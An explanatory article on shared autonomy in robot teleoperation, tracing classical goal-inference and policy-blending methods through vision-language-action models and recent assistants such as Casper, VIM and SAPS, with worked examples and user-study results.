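# Robot Foundation Models as Assistants to Teleoperators

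## Teleoperation, shared autonomy and pretrained robot policies

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance through a joystick, headset, gamepad or similar device. People use it in places they cannot safely enter, such as orbit or the inside of a damaged reactor, or when their own arms cannot do the work, as with a robot arm on a wheelchair. The person who controls or supervises the robot is the operator. Shared autonomy, which many authors call shared control, lies between an operator commanding every movement and a robot working alone. It covers any arrangement in which a person and an automatic controller jointly determine what the robot does.

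For most of the history of shared autonomy, engineers built the automatic part of the system for one task or a small family of tasks. Robot foundation models, by contrast, are large models, pretrained on varied data, that can control robots in many tasks. Their use as assistants to operators is recent, and it shares most of its problems and much of its mathematics with older work.

### Why control at a distance is hard

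A robot arm needs at least six joints to place its hand at any point and angle, and many arms have seven. An ordinary joystick has only two axes, so the operator must either switch between modes or leave some of the motion to software. With modes, the same push slides the hand sideways in one mode and tilts the wrist in another. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) adds that input devices are often noisy, and that the mismatch makes the work tedious and many goals impossible to achieve.

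A robot that copies its operator's arm movements can still be hard to control. In *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013), people steered HERB, a two-armed household robot, through a system that tracked their bodies. HERB's limbs differ from a person's in proportions and joint limits, and the operators could not feel the robot's posture or what its fingers touched. They kept correcting, stopping and starting again, and they knocked the robot into the table.

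Operators also have trouble seeing what they are doing. A camera image flattens the scene, so the gap between fingertip and cup handle is hard to judge, and the robot's hand often hides the object just as it closes. Commands and images also take time to travel. For a robot on the Moon, light alone needs about two and a half seconds for the round trip. An operator who reacts to an old image tends to overcorrect, so careful operators move a little, wait, and move again. A grasp that takes a second by hand can take a minute this way, and repeating this for a whole shift is exhausting.

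### From supervisory control to shared autonomy

Research on easing this burden goes back at least to 1963, when Goertz worked on remote manipulators for radioactive material, according to Dragan and colleagues. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, describes Ferrell and Sheridan's supervisory control, in which the operator issues high-level commands, such as a goal, and a lower-level automatic routine carries them out. It suited settings where direct control was unworkable, such as those with long delays.

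The term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Robots in space could not yet work reliably alone, and delay and poor perception ruled out plain remote control. The laboratory's engineers wanted the operator to be more directly involved than in supervisory control, so their systems observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the motion to fit it. Engineers distinguished shared control from traded control, in which person and machine take turns. The term "shared autonomy" came some twenty years later, with projects such as ROTEX, a German space robot of the early 1990s that used its own sensor feedback to do small jobs like turning a shaft while people directed the rest. Later writers have tried to separate the two terms, but usage never settled, and Hagenow and colleagues use them interchangeably.

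Their survey also describes the field just before foundation models reached it. Of 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 in three leading robotics venues, 111 mainly aimed to improve the operator's input by cleaning up or completing a rough command. Another 43 aimed to reduce how much input the operator must give, 31 to free the operator's time, and 10 to let one person direct several robots. Only three papers, all from 2024, used large language models.

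### Blending two commands

Suppose the operator pushes the joystick one way and the robot's software would move another way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a blend of two policies, a policy being the rule or trained model that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. At each instant the operator's device yields a command U, the robot computes the action P that it predicts the operator wants, and the arm executes

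$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P .$$

The weight α runs from 0, which is plain teleoperation, to 1, where the robot acts alone. If α is 0.25, the operator commands 4 centimetres per second straight ahead, and the robot plans 4 centimetres per second to the left, the hand moves 3 centimetres per second ahead and 1 to the left. The rule that sets α is called the arbitration. Many earlier schemes are special cases of this weighting. For instance, if a robot takes over the grasp once the hand is close enough, α jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed distance.

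The robot needs a goal to compute P. In *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), it lists possible goals on the spot and picks the one that best explains the movement so far. For each goal, it adds the cost of the path already travelled to the cost of the lowest-cost way to finish, then compares the sum with the lowest cost of reaching that goal from the start. The robot is less likely to pick a goal if the path so far would be a big detour on the way to it.

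Suppose two cups are both 30 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 10 centimetres to the left of the centre line and the other 10 centimetres to the right. Each is 31.6 centimetres away. The operator moves the hand 10 centimetres straight towards the left cup. If cost is distance, the total for the left cup is still 31.6. The total for the right cup is now 34.4, the 10 already travelled plus 24.4 remaining, so the left cup is the better guess.

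Dragan and colleagues tested how strongly a robot should act on its prediction of the operator's goal, using eight students and the robot HERB. Two objects stood on a table, and the target was always the farther one. The robot's confidence was defined as its closeness to the predicted object. In a "timid" mode, α grew with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. The researchers also controlled the predictions. In half the trials they gave the robot the true goal, and in the other half it headed for the nearer, wrong object until the operator had pulled it away.

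A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds to a task on average, more than the 22.9 seconds added by a target at the edge of reach. The aggressive mode was faster for every participant when the prediction was right and the reach was hard, but the timid mode was faster when the prediction was wrong. From these data the researchers estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. The study had eight participants and one kind of task, which is too little to make the exact figure reliable. It is more believable that wrong help loses more time than right help saves, because the operator has to notice the mistake, fight it and then still do the task.

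### Keeping several goals in play

A robot that commits to one goal misses chances to help before the operator's goal is clear. At the start of the two-cup task, nobody can tell which cup the operator wants, but moving straight ahead helps with either. Javdani and colleagues built their method on this observation. The robot assigns a probability to every goal on its list and picks the action that minimizes the expected remaining cost across all of them.

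The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Let g be a goal, x the position of the hand and u an input from the operator. After t inputs,

$$p(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_t) \;\propto\; p(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(u_i \mid x_i, g).$$

The last factor is a model of the operator, who is assumed to be roughly efficient, so the probability of an input falls exponentially as the input becomes less efficient for reaching g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator who wants the left cup pushes left 50% of the time, forward 40% and right 10%, with left and right swapped for the right cup. Each cup starts with a 50% probability of being the goal. A forward push is equally likely under either goal, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged. A left push is five times as likely if the left cup is the goal, so it raises that cup's probability to 83%. A second left push, with the same odds, raises it to 96%.

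Only the operator's inputs count as evidence here, not the path of the hand. If the robot is already pulling towards the left cup, the path will bend left, and a predictor that uses the path will count the effect of its own guess as further evidence for that guess.

For the choice of action, write $Q_g(x,a,u)$ for the cost of taking action a now and then finishing well, if the goal is g. The robot looks for the action with the lowest value of

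$$\sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u).$$

With distance as the cost again, compare two possible steps of 5 centimetres from the starting point.

| Step of 5 cm | Left to go, left cup | Left to go, right cup | Expected, at 50% left | Expected, at 83% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 26.9 cm | 26.9 cm | 26.9 cm | 26.9 cm |
| Towards the left cup | 26.6 cm | 27.8 cm | 27.2 cm | 26.8 cm |

Without any information about which cup the operator wants, the robot should go straight ahead. After one push to the left, it should turn left. The blending method might give no help in the same position, because when confidence is based on distance, a hand 31.6 centimetres from the nearest cup can be too far away for help to begin.

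The full method also penalizes the robot for departing from the operator's command, by the square of the difference. This penalty matters most when the hand is exactly between the cups. Every centimetre gained towards one is then lost towards the other, so when each cup is 50% likely to be the goal, no movement lowers the expected distance, and the robot does as the operator says. Finding the best action under uncertainty is intractable, so Javdani and colleagues evaluate each action as if the goal would become known after the next step. This approximation is the "hindsight optimization" of their title. A robot that plans this way never moves just to learn what the operator wants, which is tolerable because the operator keeps supplying input.

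Ten people with robotics experience used both this method and blending to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with two joysticks. The new method was faster and needed less input, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants still tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.90 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 no preference and 7 the new method, but this tendency was not statistically significant. One participant became faster with the new method but disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of it's own". Those who preferred blending had often pushed against the robot, which suggests that its simple cost function, based on distance to a grasp, did not match how they wanted to do the task.

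### What the classical methods had to know

Both methods need a list of goals. Dragan and Srinivasa's list can change from day to day as the objects on a table move, but another program still has to find the candidates, and a programmer has to decide in advance that the task is grasping. Javdani and colleagues' method needs a finite set of goals and a cost function for each. This works for grasping cups, but it is much less clear what the list would contain for wiping up a spill or folding a towel.

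In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) noted that earlier shared-autonomy methods tended to assume a known model of how the world responds to actions, a known set of possible goals, and a known model of how a person with a given goal behaves. They tried to do without all three. They used rewards to train a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the robot's observations and the operator's raw input. The system then discarded actions below a certain value and executed the remaining action closest to the operator's command. Twelve people used it to play a spacecraft-landing video game, and four used it to land a real quadrotor. The game players succeeded more often and crashed less with the system's help.

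Training a network removed the need for a list of goals, but each task needed its own reward and its own training, partly with a person in the loop. A network that had learned to land a quadrotor could not help with picking up cups. For a new task, an engineer therefore had to supply either a list of goals with their cost functions or a model trained for that task.

### Vision-language-action models

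A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot movements. It is usually built from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. A VLM has learned from web data what a cup looks like and what people mean by "put away the dishes", but it has no way to move an arm.

Developers supply that by imitation learning. They collect demonstrations, which are recordings of robots doing tasks, often under teleoperation, and pair them with instructions. They then adjust the network so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible given what the robot observed and what it had to do:

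$$\max_\theta \;\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\big].$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time t (camera images and joint positions), ℓ is the instruction, and θ is the network's weights. The expectation is an average over the recorded data. The objective doesn't include a list of goals or a cost function for reaching them.

The symbol $a_{t:t+H}$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once. Large networks are slow compared with the motors they command, and a chunk lets the robot keep moving between predictions. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 25 actions would cover half a second. The drawback for an assistant is that the robot will execute the whole chunk regardless of what the operator does in the meantime, unless the designer provides a way to interrupt or alter it.

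Many recent VLAs generate their chunks by flow matching, which moves random noise step by step towards a plausible action. In training, the computer takes a recorded chunk a and a chunk of pure noise ω, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega .$$

The network takes the mixture, the images and the instruction as input and learns to predict ω − a, the direction from the recorded action to the noise. At run time it starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. Suppose the action is a single number, such as the speed of one joint, with a recorded value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. The difference is −1.2. If the network predicted this perfectly, subtracting a tenth of −1.2 at each of ten steps would move the value from −0.4 to 0.8. In actual use there is no recorded action, and the network predicts a new direction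 at every step.

The starting noise matters because there is often more than one good way to act. If half the demonstrators went around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicted the average would drive the hand into the bottle. A flow-matching model can produce either route, depending on the noise. An operator can also influence which of several plausible actions the model produces by nudging it while it generates the action.

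*π0.5* (Black, Brown et al., 2025) describes a VLA of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence, on which several later assistants build. The team trained it in two stages. In the first, of 280,000 steps, the model learned from data from many kinds of robots, web images with captions and questions, and about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in some 100 homes. The housework recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in this stage. The model represented actions as discrete tokens, like words, to speed up training. In the second stage, of 80,000 steps, the team added a smaller network, the "action expert", which produces continuous movements by flow matching, and narrowed the data towards household work.

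Given a broad command such as "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first generates a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". It then generates an action chunk for that subtask in ten denoising steps. The output sets 18 or 19 target values, 50 times a second, for two arms, their grippers, a torso lift and a wheeled base. Simple controllers track these targets without a separate planner or collision detection. Black and colleagues ran π0.5 in three homes absent from the training data. It put dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket, in tasks that mostly took two to five minutes.

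### What a pretrained policy could add, and what it leaves open

A single model is attractive for teleoperation because it already has passable skills for many household tasks, and a sentence is enough to select one. Engineers do not have to list the possible goals, such as cups, or define a cost function for reaching each one. It can also be instructed to do tasks such as wiping a table, which have no natural list of goals.

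Using a VLA still leaves the problem of determining the operator's intent. The model needs an instruction, and an operator using a joystick has not necessarily given one. A person or another system must turn the operator's movements into a sentence or feed them into the model in another form. π0.5 also lacks anything like the table of goal probabilities that classical methods used to determine when to help. Hagenow and colleagues point to early attempts at a replacement, including triggers that call a person when uncertainty in a VLA's output tokens is high, but they judge that reliable triggers need more work.

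The models also fail. π0.5 had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away, an error an operator would spot at once. Hagenow and colleagues call autonomy with generative models still "brittle", and how much an operator can hand over to current policies depends largely on how well they work in new settings. Even if the failures stopped, there would still be a reason to keep a person involved. When several routes or objects are equally plausible, the model can pick any of them, and only the operator knows which one is wanted.

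The 16% threshold from the HERB study came from a different robot, a different task and a crude predictor, so the exact figure does not apply to pretrained policies. But a skilful pretrained policy that is often wrong about the goal could still leave an operator worse off than no policy at all.

### Measures

Researchers judge these systems mainly by four quantities, and each of them can mislead.

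*Success rate* is the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Some studies give partial credit instead. Under the π0.5 scoring scheme, a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink scores about 50%, so a score of 80% doesn't necessarily mean that the robot completed the task in 80% of attempts.

*Completion time* runs from the start of the task to its end, and it depends on how researchers handle failures. Javdani and colleagues discarded failed grasps and had participants repeat them. This is reasonable with two failures per system, but it would make a system that failed often look better than it was.

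*Share of time under human control* is the time during which the operator's commands drive the robot, divided by the total time. An operator who steers for 15 seconds of a one-minute task has a share of 25%. The measure suits systems in which control passes back and forth between the operator and the robot's policy. It suits blending poorly because both act at once, so researchers may measure the amount of operator input instead. A low share is good only if the task also succeeds, since the share is also low when an operator fails to step in.

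*NASA-TLX*, the task load index, is a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task they have just done. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed, and lower scores mean less workload. It was the most common evaluation tool in Hagenow and colleagues' survey. The ratings reflect how the work felt, usually after a short session with a small group. They can disagree with measured task times, just as the participants who worked faster with Javdani's method still leaned towards the slower one.

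## Casper: guessing the operator's goal and offering to finish the job

Classical shared autonomy needed a list of possible goals before it could help. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained VLM to write that list from the robot's camera image while the operator is driving. The system compares the operator's recent movements with the list to guess the goal. When the guess looks reliable, it asks aloud whether the robot should take over. If the operator agrees, the robot does that one step alone and then returns control.

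The robot was a TIAGo, a wheeled machine with two arms and a camera on its head. The operator steered it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that responds to pushes and twists in every direction, and watched the live camera image on a laptop. The VLM was GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with no extra training for the job.

### From camera images to a guess

Casper represents a goal as a skill and an object, such as "pick up" and "the red toy". It treats a longer job as a series of these pairs and works on one at a time.

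An object detector first finds and outlines the objects in view. The VLM then takes the image, the list of skills and a record of the robot's past actions, and lists the plausible pairs as multiple-choice options. The prompt includes some hand-written rules, such as listing picking or placing only for objects within 0.7 metres, because the robot has to drive to anything farther away.

A second VLM receives this list, a series of reduced camera images from the last stretch of control, and the positions of the robot's base and hand. To make the movement easier to read, Casper labels the objects in the images, colours in the gripper and draws an arrow along its path. The VLM then picks one option, taking earlier refusals into account. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the robot is near a shelf with a comedy and a thriller, and the operator has just stopped it from picking up the comedy,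 so the thriller is now the more likely target.

Liu and colleagues use a jar of pasta to show why distance alone is a poor guide to the operator's goal. The operator is moving the jar towards both a laptop and a cooking pot, and the laptop is closer. An assistant that ranks goals by distance picks the laptop, although a person watching would expect the pasta to go into the pot.

Bayes' rule, which the classical methods used, can express the difference. Suppose the movement fits the laptop three times as well as the pot, but people are 100 times as likely to pour pasta into a pot as onto a laptop. The pot is then about 33 times as probable as the laptop. Many classical systems started with all goals equally likely, so their predictions depended only on the movement. Casper does not calculate these probabilities, but its VLM has learned from its training data what people usually do with pasta.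 In a test on recorded movements, an older method predicted that the operator wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener, because the gripper had moved closer to it. Casper correctly chose the pan.

### The vote

Common sense does not help much when the operator has barely started to move. If the robot begins to turn in a room full of furniture, it could be heading for any of several pieces. Casper therefore puts the same question to the VLM several times in parallel and counts the answers. Let K be the number of calls, $\hat z^k$ the answer from call k, and $\hat z^{\text{mode}}$ the most common answer. Casper makes an offer only if

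$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}\big(\hat z^k = \hat z^{\text{mode}}\big) \ge \eta .$$

The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ, so the sum is the number of votes for the winner. The threshold η is the number of votes needed.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the vote with a pink toy and a red toy. Suppose Casper makes five calls (the numbers here are invented). If the operator is clearly reaching for the pink toy, each call has a 90% chance of returning it. If the target is ambiguous, each call is equally likely to return either toy.

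| Votes needed, out of 5 | Chance of offering the pink toy, clear case | Chance of offering either toy, ambiguous case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 92% | 38% |
| 5 | 59% | 6% |

With a threshold of three, the vote never blocks an offer in the ambiguous case, because one of the two toys always gets at least three of the five votes. A threshold of five makes premature offers rare, but even in the clear case the operator often has to keep steering until the next round of calls. Four is a compromise, though half of the offers it allows in the ambiguous case would name the wrong toy.

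This calculation assumes that the calls make mistakes independently. But they share the same images, prompt and model, so they can all make the same mistake. The vote catches guesses that change from call to call, but not errors that the model makes every time.

The vote still helped in practice. When Liu and colleagues removed it, a larger share of Casper's predictions were wrong, whatever the length of the movement history. In one example, an operator carried a toy towards a basket and a bag. Casper made no prediction after 40 timesteps, when the direction was still unclear, but correctly identified the intended container after 100.

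Longer histories also made the guesses more accurate. The researchers tried lengths from 4 to 140 timesteps and found little improvement beyond 100, so they used 100 in the user study. With a longer history, the operator does more of the step by hand before getting help. The markings on the images improved the success rate of the guesses by 5.7% on average, but Casper still beat the older methods by more than 10% without them.

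### Asking before acting

Once enough votes agree, the laptop plays a spoken question, such as "Do you want to pick up the screwdriver on the top right corner?" The operator presses one key to accept and another to refuse. If the operator refuses, they keep steering and Casper tries again later. If they accept, another VLM call supplies the details the skill needs, such as which labelled object to grasp. Conventional software then calculates the arm's joint angles or a path for the wheels.

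A wrong guess does less harm this way than it did on HERB, because the robot acts on a guess only after the operator agrees to it. The VLM also runs in the background, so the operator does not have to wait for it. But every question interrupts the operator, and an assistant that keeps asking the wrong one can still be a nuisance.

### The user study

Thirteen able-bodied people tried Casper on three everyday tasks in a public building. In the shelf task, they used the robot to take a jar of pasta from a shelf, drove it to a table and poured the pasta into a container. The toy task had five steps, including opening a door with a key card and putting the toy in a container on a table. In the door task, they drove the robot to a door and opened it. The task included three doors that worked in different ways. Every step offered several plausible choices.

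The participants also used plain teleoperation and two older assistants, HAT and RBII. HAT picks the nearest goal, and RBII updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule as the gripper moves. Both could only handle grasping, so Casper chose the skill, and HAT or RBII chose the object. Casper's software also carried out the skills. The comparison with them therefore mostly tests how well each method identifies the object.

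| | Plain teleoperation | HAT | RBII | Casper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, shelf | 75.0% | 8.3% | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| Success, toy | 79.2% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 91.2% |
| Success, door | 75.0% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 91.2% |
| Average success | 76.4% | 40.3% | 45.0% | 88.9% |
| Average time | 256.0 s | 248.0 s | 253.1 s | 218.5 s |

(Casper's three success rates, as printed, average 88.6%, a difference too small to matter.)

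On average, participants did far worse with either of the older assistants than with no assistant. They had to finish within a time limit to succeed, so losing time to wrong guesses could make them fail. Casper, which had the same skills as the older assistants but guessed better, beat plain teleoperation by 12.5 percentage points.

The gain in speed was smaller, with Casper cutting the average time by 15%, and by only 7% in the toy task. Several participants found it slow, especially when control passed between them and the robot. One said that the robot sometimes understood the goal but failed to carry it out, and ended up in a position from which it was harder to steer. Accepting help could therefore make the job harder even when Casper had guessed the goal correctly.

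Participants reported less workload with Casper than with plain teleoperation on every NASA-TLX scale except their own performance, where the difference was not statistically significant. They also rated Casper higher on satisfaction, including trust. None of them had a motor impairment, so the study doesn't show how well Casper works for people who do, who may be among those who need it most.

### What the library leaves out

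Casper has eight skills: going to a landmark, driving to a point near an object, picking up, placing, pouring, tapping a key card, pushing a door and pressing a button. The VLM can recognise a sponge and a dirty table, but Casper cannot offer to wipe the table because it has no wiping skill. To add a skill, a programmer writes a description for the VLM, specifies what information the skill needs and sometimes records a few arm positions. Casper describes a goal only as a skill and an object, so it also cannot specify how to do something, such as carrying a full cup slowly.

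In a later study, *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use Casper and other systems to control a robot arm at a table. Casper often guessed the wrong task even when the library contained the right skill. Participants had to keep overriding it and complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Casper took even longer in a scene for which the library had no suitable skills, because it kept trying to infer goals that it could not help with. These results suggest that Casper's success depends heavily on the model and the setting. They do not refute the original study, because the researchers were testing a rival method of their own and ran Casper on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

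Their own method keeps renewing the list of goals. A language model makes many suggestions in parallel, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when it estimates that a new suggestion would have at least a 95% chance of matching an earlier one. The estimate is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where n is the number of suggestions so far and f₁ is the number of goals suggested only once. If 20 suggestions include one such goal, the estimate is exactly 95%. The system then drops the goals suggested only once and compares the joystick input with the movement that each remaining goal would require. If none fits, the operator keeps full control. If one goal reaches a probability above 80%, the robot helps by blending, with a weight of only 0.1 on its own command.

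The language model also writes the skills as short programs and revises them using recordings of the operator doing the task. In the unfamiliar scene, participants had to do everything by hand on the first run, but by the third run all of them succeeded. They spent less time steering than with plain teleoperation, although the tasks took about as long overall. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this method.

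### VIM: turning the guess into an instruction

Another way to avoid a fixed library is to give the inferred goal to a VLA as an instruction. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Vision-Intention Model (VIM) for this purpose. VIM describes the operator's current action, such as "pick up the apple", and the "mission" that the action serves, such as "put the apple on the plate". The VLA needs the mission because a robot given only the action would stop with the apple in its gripper.

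VIM is a version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open VLM with 27 billion parameters. It takes four images in time order from each camera (usually one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist) and a list of the actions already completed in the current mission. It writes both descriptions in one pass, without a list of options to choose from. It receives no signal from the operator's control device, so it has to infer the movement from the images.

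To train their model, Jia and colleagues needed videos with each action and mission labeled, but most robot datasets have only one instruction per recording. They used a GPT model to split the instructions into actions and group the actions into missions, and used another model to find where each action began and ended. People checked about half the recordings. The dataset has 6,600 recordings from eleven sources, with 13,653 actions and 9,702 missions. The team cut six image sequences from each training action, including some that stopped well before its end, so the model would learn to predict early. They trained only a small set of added weights, which took about 13 hours on one A100 processor.

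They then tested VIM on 550 new recordings, at nine points in each action. They used a separate language model to score how similar in meaning VIM's description was to the correct label. A description identical to the label scores 1.

| Model | Action | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.581 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3.5-27B without the extra training | 0.581 | 0.564 |
| VIM | 0.825 | 0.821 |
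| VIM, on labels absent from its training data | 0.726 | 0.717 |

Some of VIM's lead probably comes from learning the wording of the dataset's labels, which raises its score. But VIM also clearly outperformed the other models on labels it had never seen, where the best of the others scored 0.570 for actions and 0.564 for missions.

VIM scored 0.776 for both at the start of an action, before the images showed any of the movement. Near the end, its scores had risen only to 0.855 and 0.849. Most of its success therefore comes from the scene and the list of completed actions. Those are enough when the table holds an egg and an egg tray, but when an apple and a banana are within reach, only the operator's movement can show which one they want.

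### The handover to a VLA

Jia and colleagues also tested VIM on a real robot arm, which an operator controlled with a motion-tracking glove. The operator read the predicted mission and approved it if it was right. A version of the VLA π0.5 then used the approved mission as its instruction and continued the task. The operator could take control back and hand it over again later.

The team ran each model five times on each of five tasks: placing an apple, placing a banana, putting an egg in a tray, sweeping up trash with a tool, and putting several fruits on a plate. The operator spent 34.6% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-4o in the same role, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. In the sweeping task, neither GPT model produced a usable mission, so the operator had to do all the work.

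These percentages compare VIM with other models, not with plain teleoperation. The VLA also moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so less steering did not always make the task faster. VIM can describe any goal, but the VLA must be able to achieve it, and the team had trained π0.5 on 530 demonstrations of these same five tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a sentence can replace a menu of skills, but not that the robot can achieve every goal a sentence can describe.

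VIM also has no equivalent of Casper's vote, so the operator's approval is the only check on a wrong guess. Jia and colleagues name the lack of a reliable confidence estimate as an open problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses a related problem, where a VLM checks the actions a policy proposes. It calibrates the VLM's uncertainty so that the system can reach a chosen success rate by asking for clarification or retraining the policy when necessary. The method assumes that the system correctly predicts the results of its actions, which is hard to guarantee on a real robot.

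### Why seconds matter

VIM took 0.70 to 0.81 seconds per prediction on a consumer graphics card, depending on the task. Over the internet, GPT-5.6 Luna took 1.92 to 2.27 seconds and GPT-4o took 3.09 to 3.53. A delay of a few seconds matters here because many robot actions last no longer than that.

Suppose an operator needs three seconds to reach for an apple and grasp it, and the model receives its images after one second. VIM's answer arrives at about 1.8 seconds, while the operator is still reaching. GPT-4o's arrives after more than four seconds, when an offer to pick up the apple is useless because it is already in the gripper. The predicted mission of putting the apple on a plate may still be correct, which is another advantage of predicting missions. But if the operator has put the apple down and started on a banana, the mission is out of date too. Even when the guess is still right,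 the operator has been steering throughout the delay, so the assistant can save less work.

The delay matters less if the operator names the target. *From Perception to Assistance* (da Silva, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a four-legged robot with an arm, in which the operator types a description such as "wheel valve". A VLM takes a median of 2.2 seconds to find the object, and a faster model then tracks it. Since a valve stays where it is, an answer two seconds old is still correct. The operator can guide the arm with some assistance or raise two fingers to have the robot complete the grasp alone. The autonomous mode succeeded in four of five trials on each of two tasks.

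### Help without a list or a question

Two other systems find possible goals in the scene and start helping without asking first. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) describe VOSA, which uses a depth camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects, and a clustering program uses that number to divide the camera's 3D points into groups. The centre of each group becomes a possible goal. VOSA then scores each goal g by

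$$c_g = 0.3\,(u_h \cdot u_g) + 0.7\,e^{-d_g}.$$

The first term is larger when the operator's command $u_h$ points in the same direction as the robot's own movement towards the goal, $u_g$. The second is larger when the distance to the goal, $d_g$, is small. The robot blends its command with the operator's and gives its own a weight of at most 0.8.

Eighteen people compared VOSA with plain teleoperation and with an assistant that used a fixed list of goals. In one task, the target was behind and between two other objects, which were the only ones on the fixed list. The fixed-list assistant kept pulling the arm towards one or the other, and one participant thought the task was impossible. VOSA found all three objects. Participants rated VOSA's helpfulness 5.16 out of 7 and the fixed-list assistant's 1.83. Still, three of the 18 preferred plain teleoperation in every task.

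VOSA can find objects that nobody listed, but it has no information about what they are for. In the pasta example, it would treat the laptop and the pot as two groups of points and favor the closer one. VOSA also needs a list of places to put things down.

TASC, by Fu, Song and colleagues (2025), uses GPT-4o to identify objects that people would use together, such as a hammer and a nail. Before a grasp, TASC limits the possible targets to objects that can act on something else. Once the operator has picked up the hammer, it limits them to objects a hammer could act on. TASC estimates the goal from the operator's movements with Bayes' rule, much as classical methods do. The operator moves the robot's hand through space, and TASC rotates it to suit the task, so the operator avoids the more awkward part of the control.

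Ten beginners tried TASC in a simulator. With it, they took an average of 54.7 seconds to put a marker in a mug, compared with 99.9 using plain teleoperation, and 72.1 seconds to hit a peg with a hammer, compared with 112.9. Putting a banana on a plate, which needs little rotation, took fewer key presses with TASC but more time, 66.4 seconds compared with 54.7. TASC divides every task into grasping one object and using it on another, so it may not work well for objects like drawers, which the robot has to grasp and pull open.

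## SAPS: mixing the operator's commands with the model's actions

Unlike Casper and VIM, SAPS (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering) doesn't have to work out what the operator wants before it can help. A VLA follows an ordinary language instruction, and the operator pushes a gamepad stick or presses keys whenever the robot starts to go wrong. The system combines the operator's command with the VLA's and sends the result to the arm. When the operator lets go, the VLA continues alone.

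Zhou, Yang and colleagues introduced *SAPS* in June 2026. They used versions of π0.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for each test environment, without modifying them. Their idea is that a VLA often has the skill to grasp an object but reaches for the wrong place when the scene differs from its training data. A short correction from the operator can bring the hand to a position that resembles the training data, so that the model can finish the task.

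The push affects the model only through the new camera images and arm position it receives before predicting its next action chunk. It does not change the actions already predicted for the rest of the current chunk.

### Three ways to set the weight

At every control step, the VLA and the operator each supply six numbers, three for moving the hand and three for rotating it. The arm executes

$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{VLA}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{operator}} .$$

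SAPS uses Dragan and Srinivasa's blending formula with a VLA in place of a motion planner. If the operator's command is almost zero (a length below 0.001), α is 1 and the model has full control. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for setting α while the operator is active.

Under *takeover*, α drops to 0 and the model's movement has no effect until the operator lets go. Under *equal blending*, α is always 0.5. The *cosine rule* sets α from the angle θ between the two commands:

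$$\cos\theta = \frac{a_{\text{operator}} \cdot a_{\text{VLA}}}{\lVert a_{\text{operator}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{VLA}}\rVert}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}} .$$

The cosine is 1 when the commands point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The second expression is a logistic function, which maps any number to a weight between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The factor of 6 makes the curve steep.

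| Angle between the commands | Model's weight | Operator's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (agreement) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 45° | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 90° (right angle) | 50% | 50% |
| 135° | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 180° (opposition) | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The model therefore keeps almost complete control as long as the operator's command roughly matches its action, and loses control when the command clearly conflicts with it. This suits an operator who wants to confirm or stop a movement, but it is less suitable for small corrections, because a push 45 degrees away from the model's direction barely changes the path.

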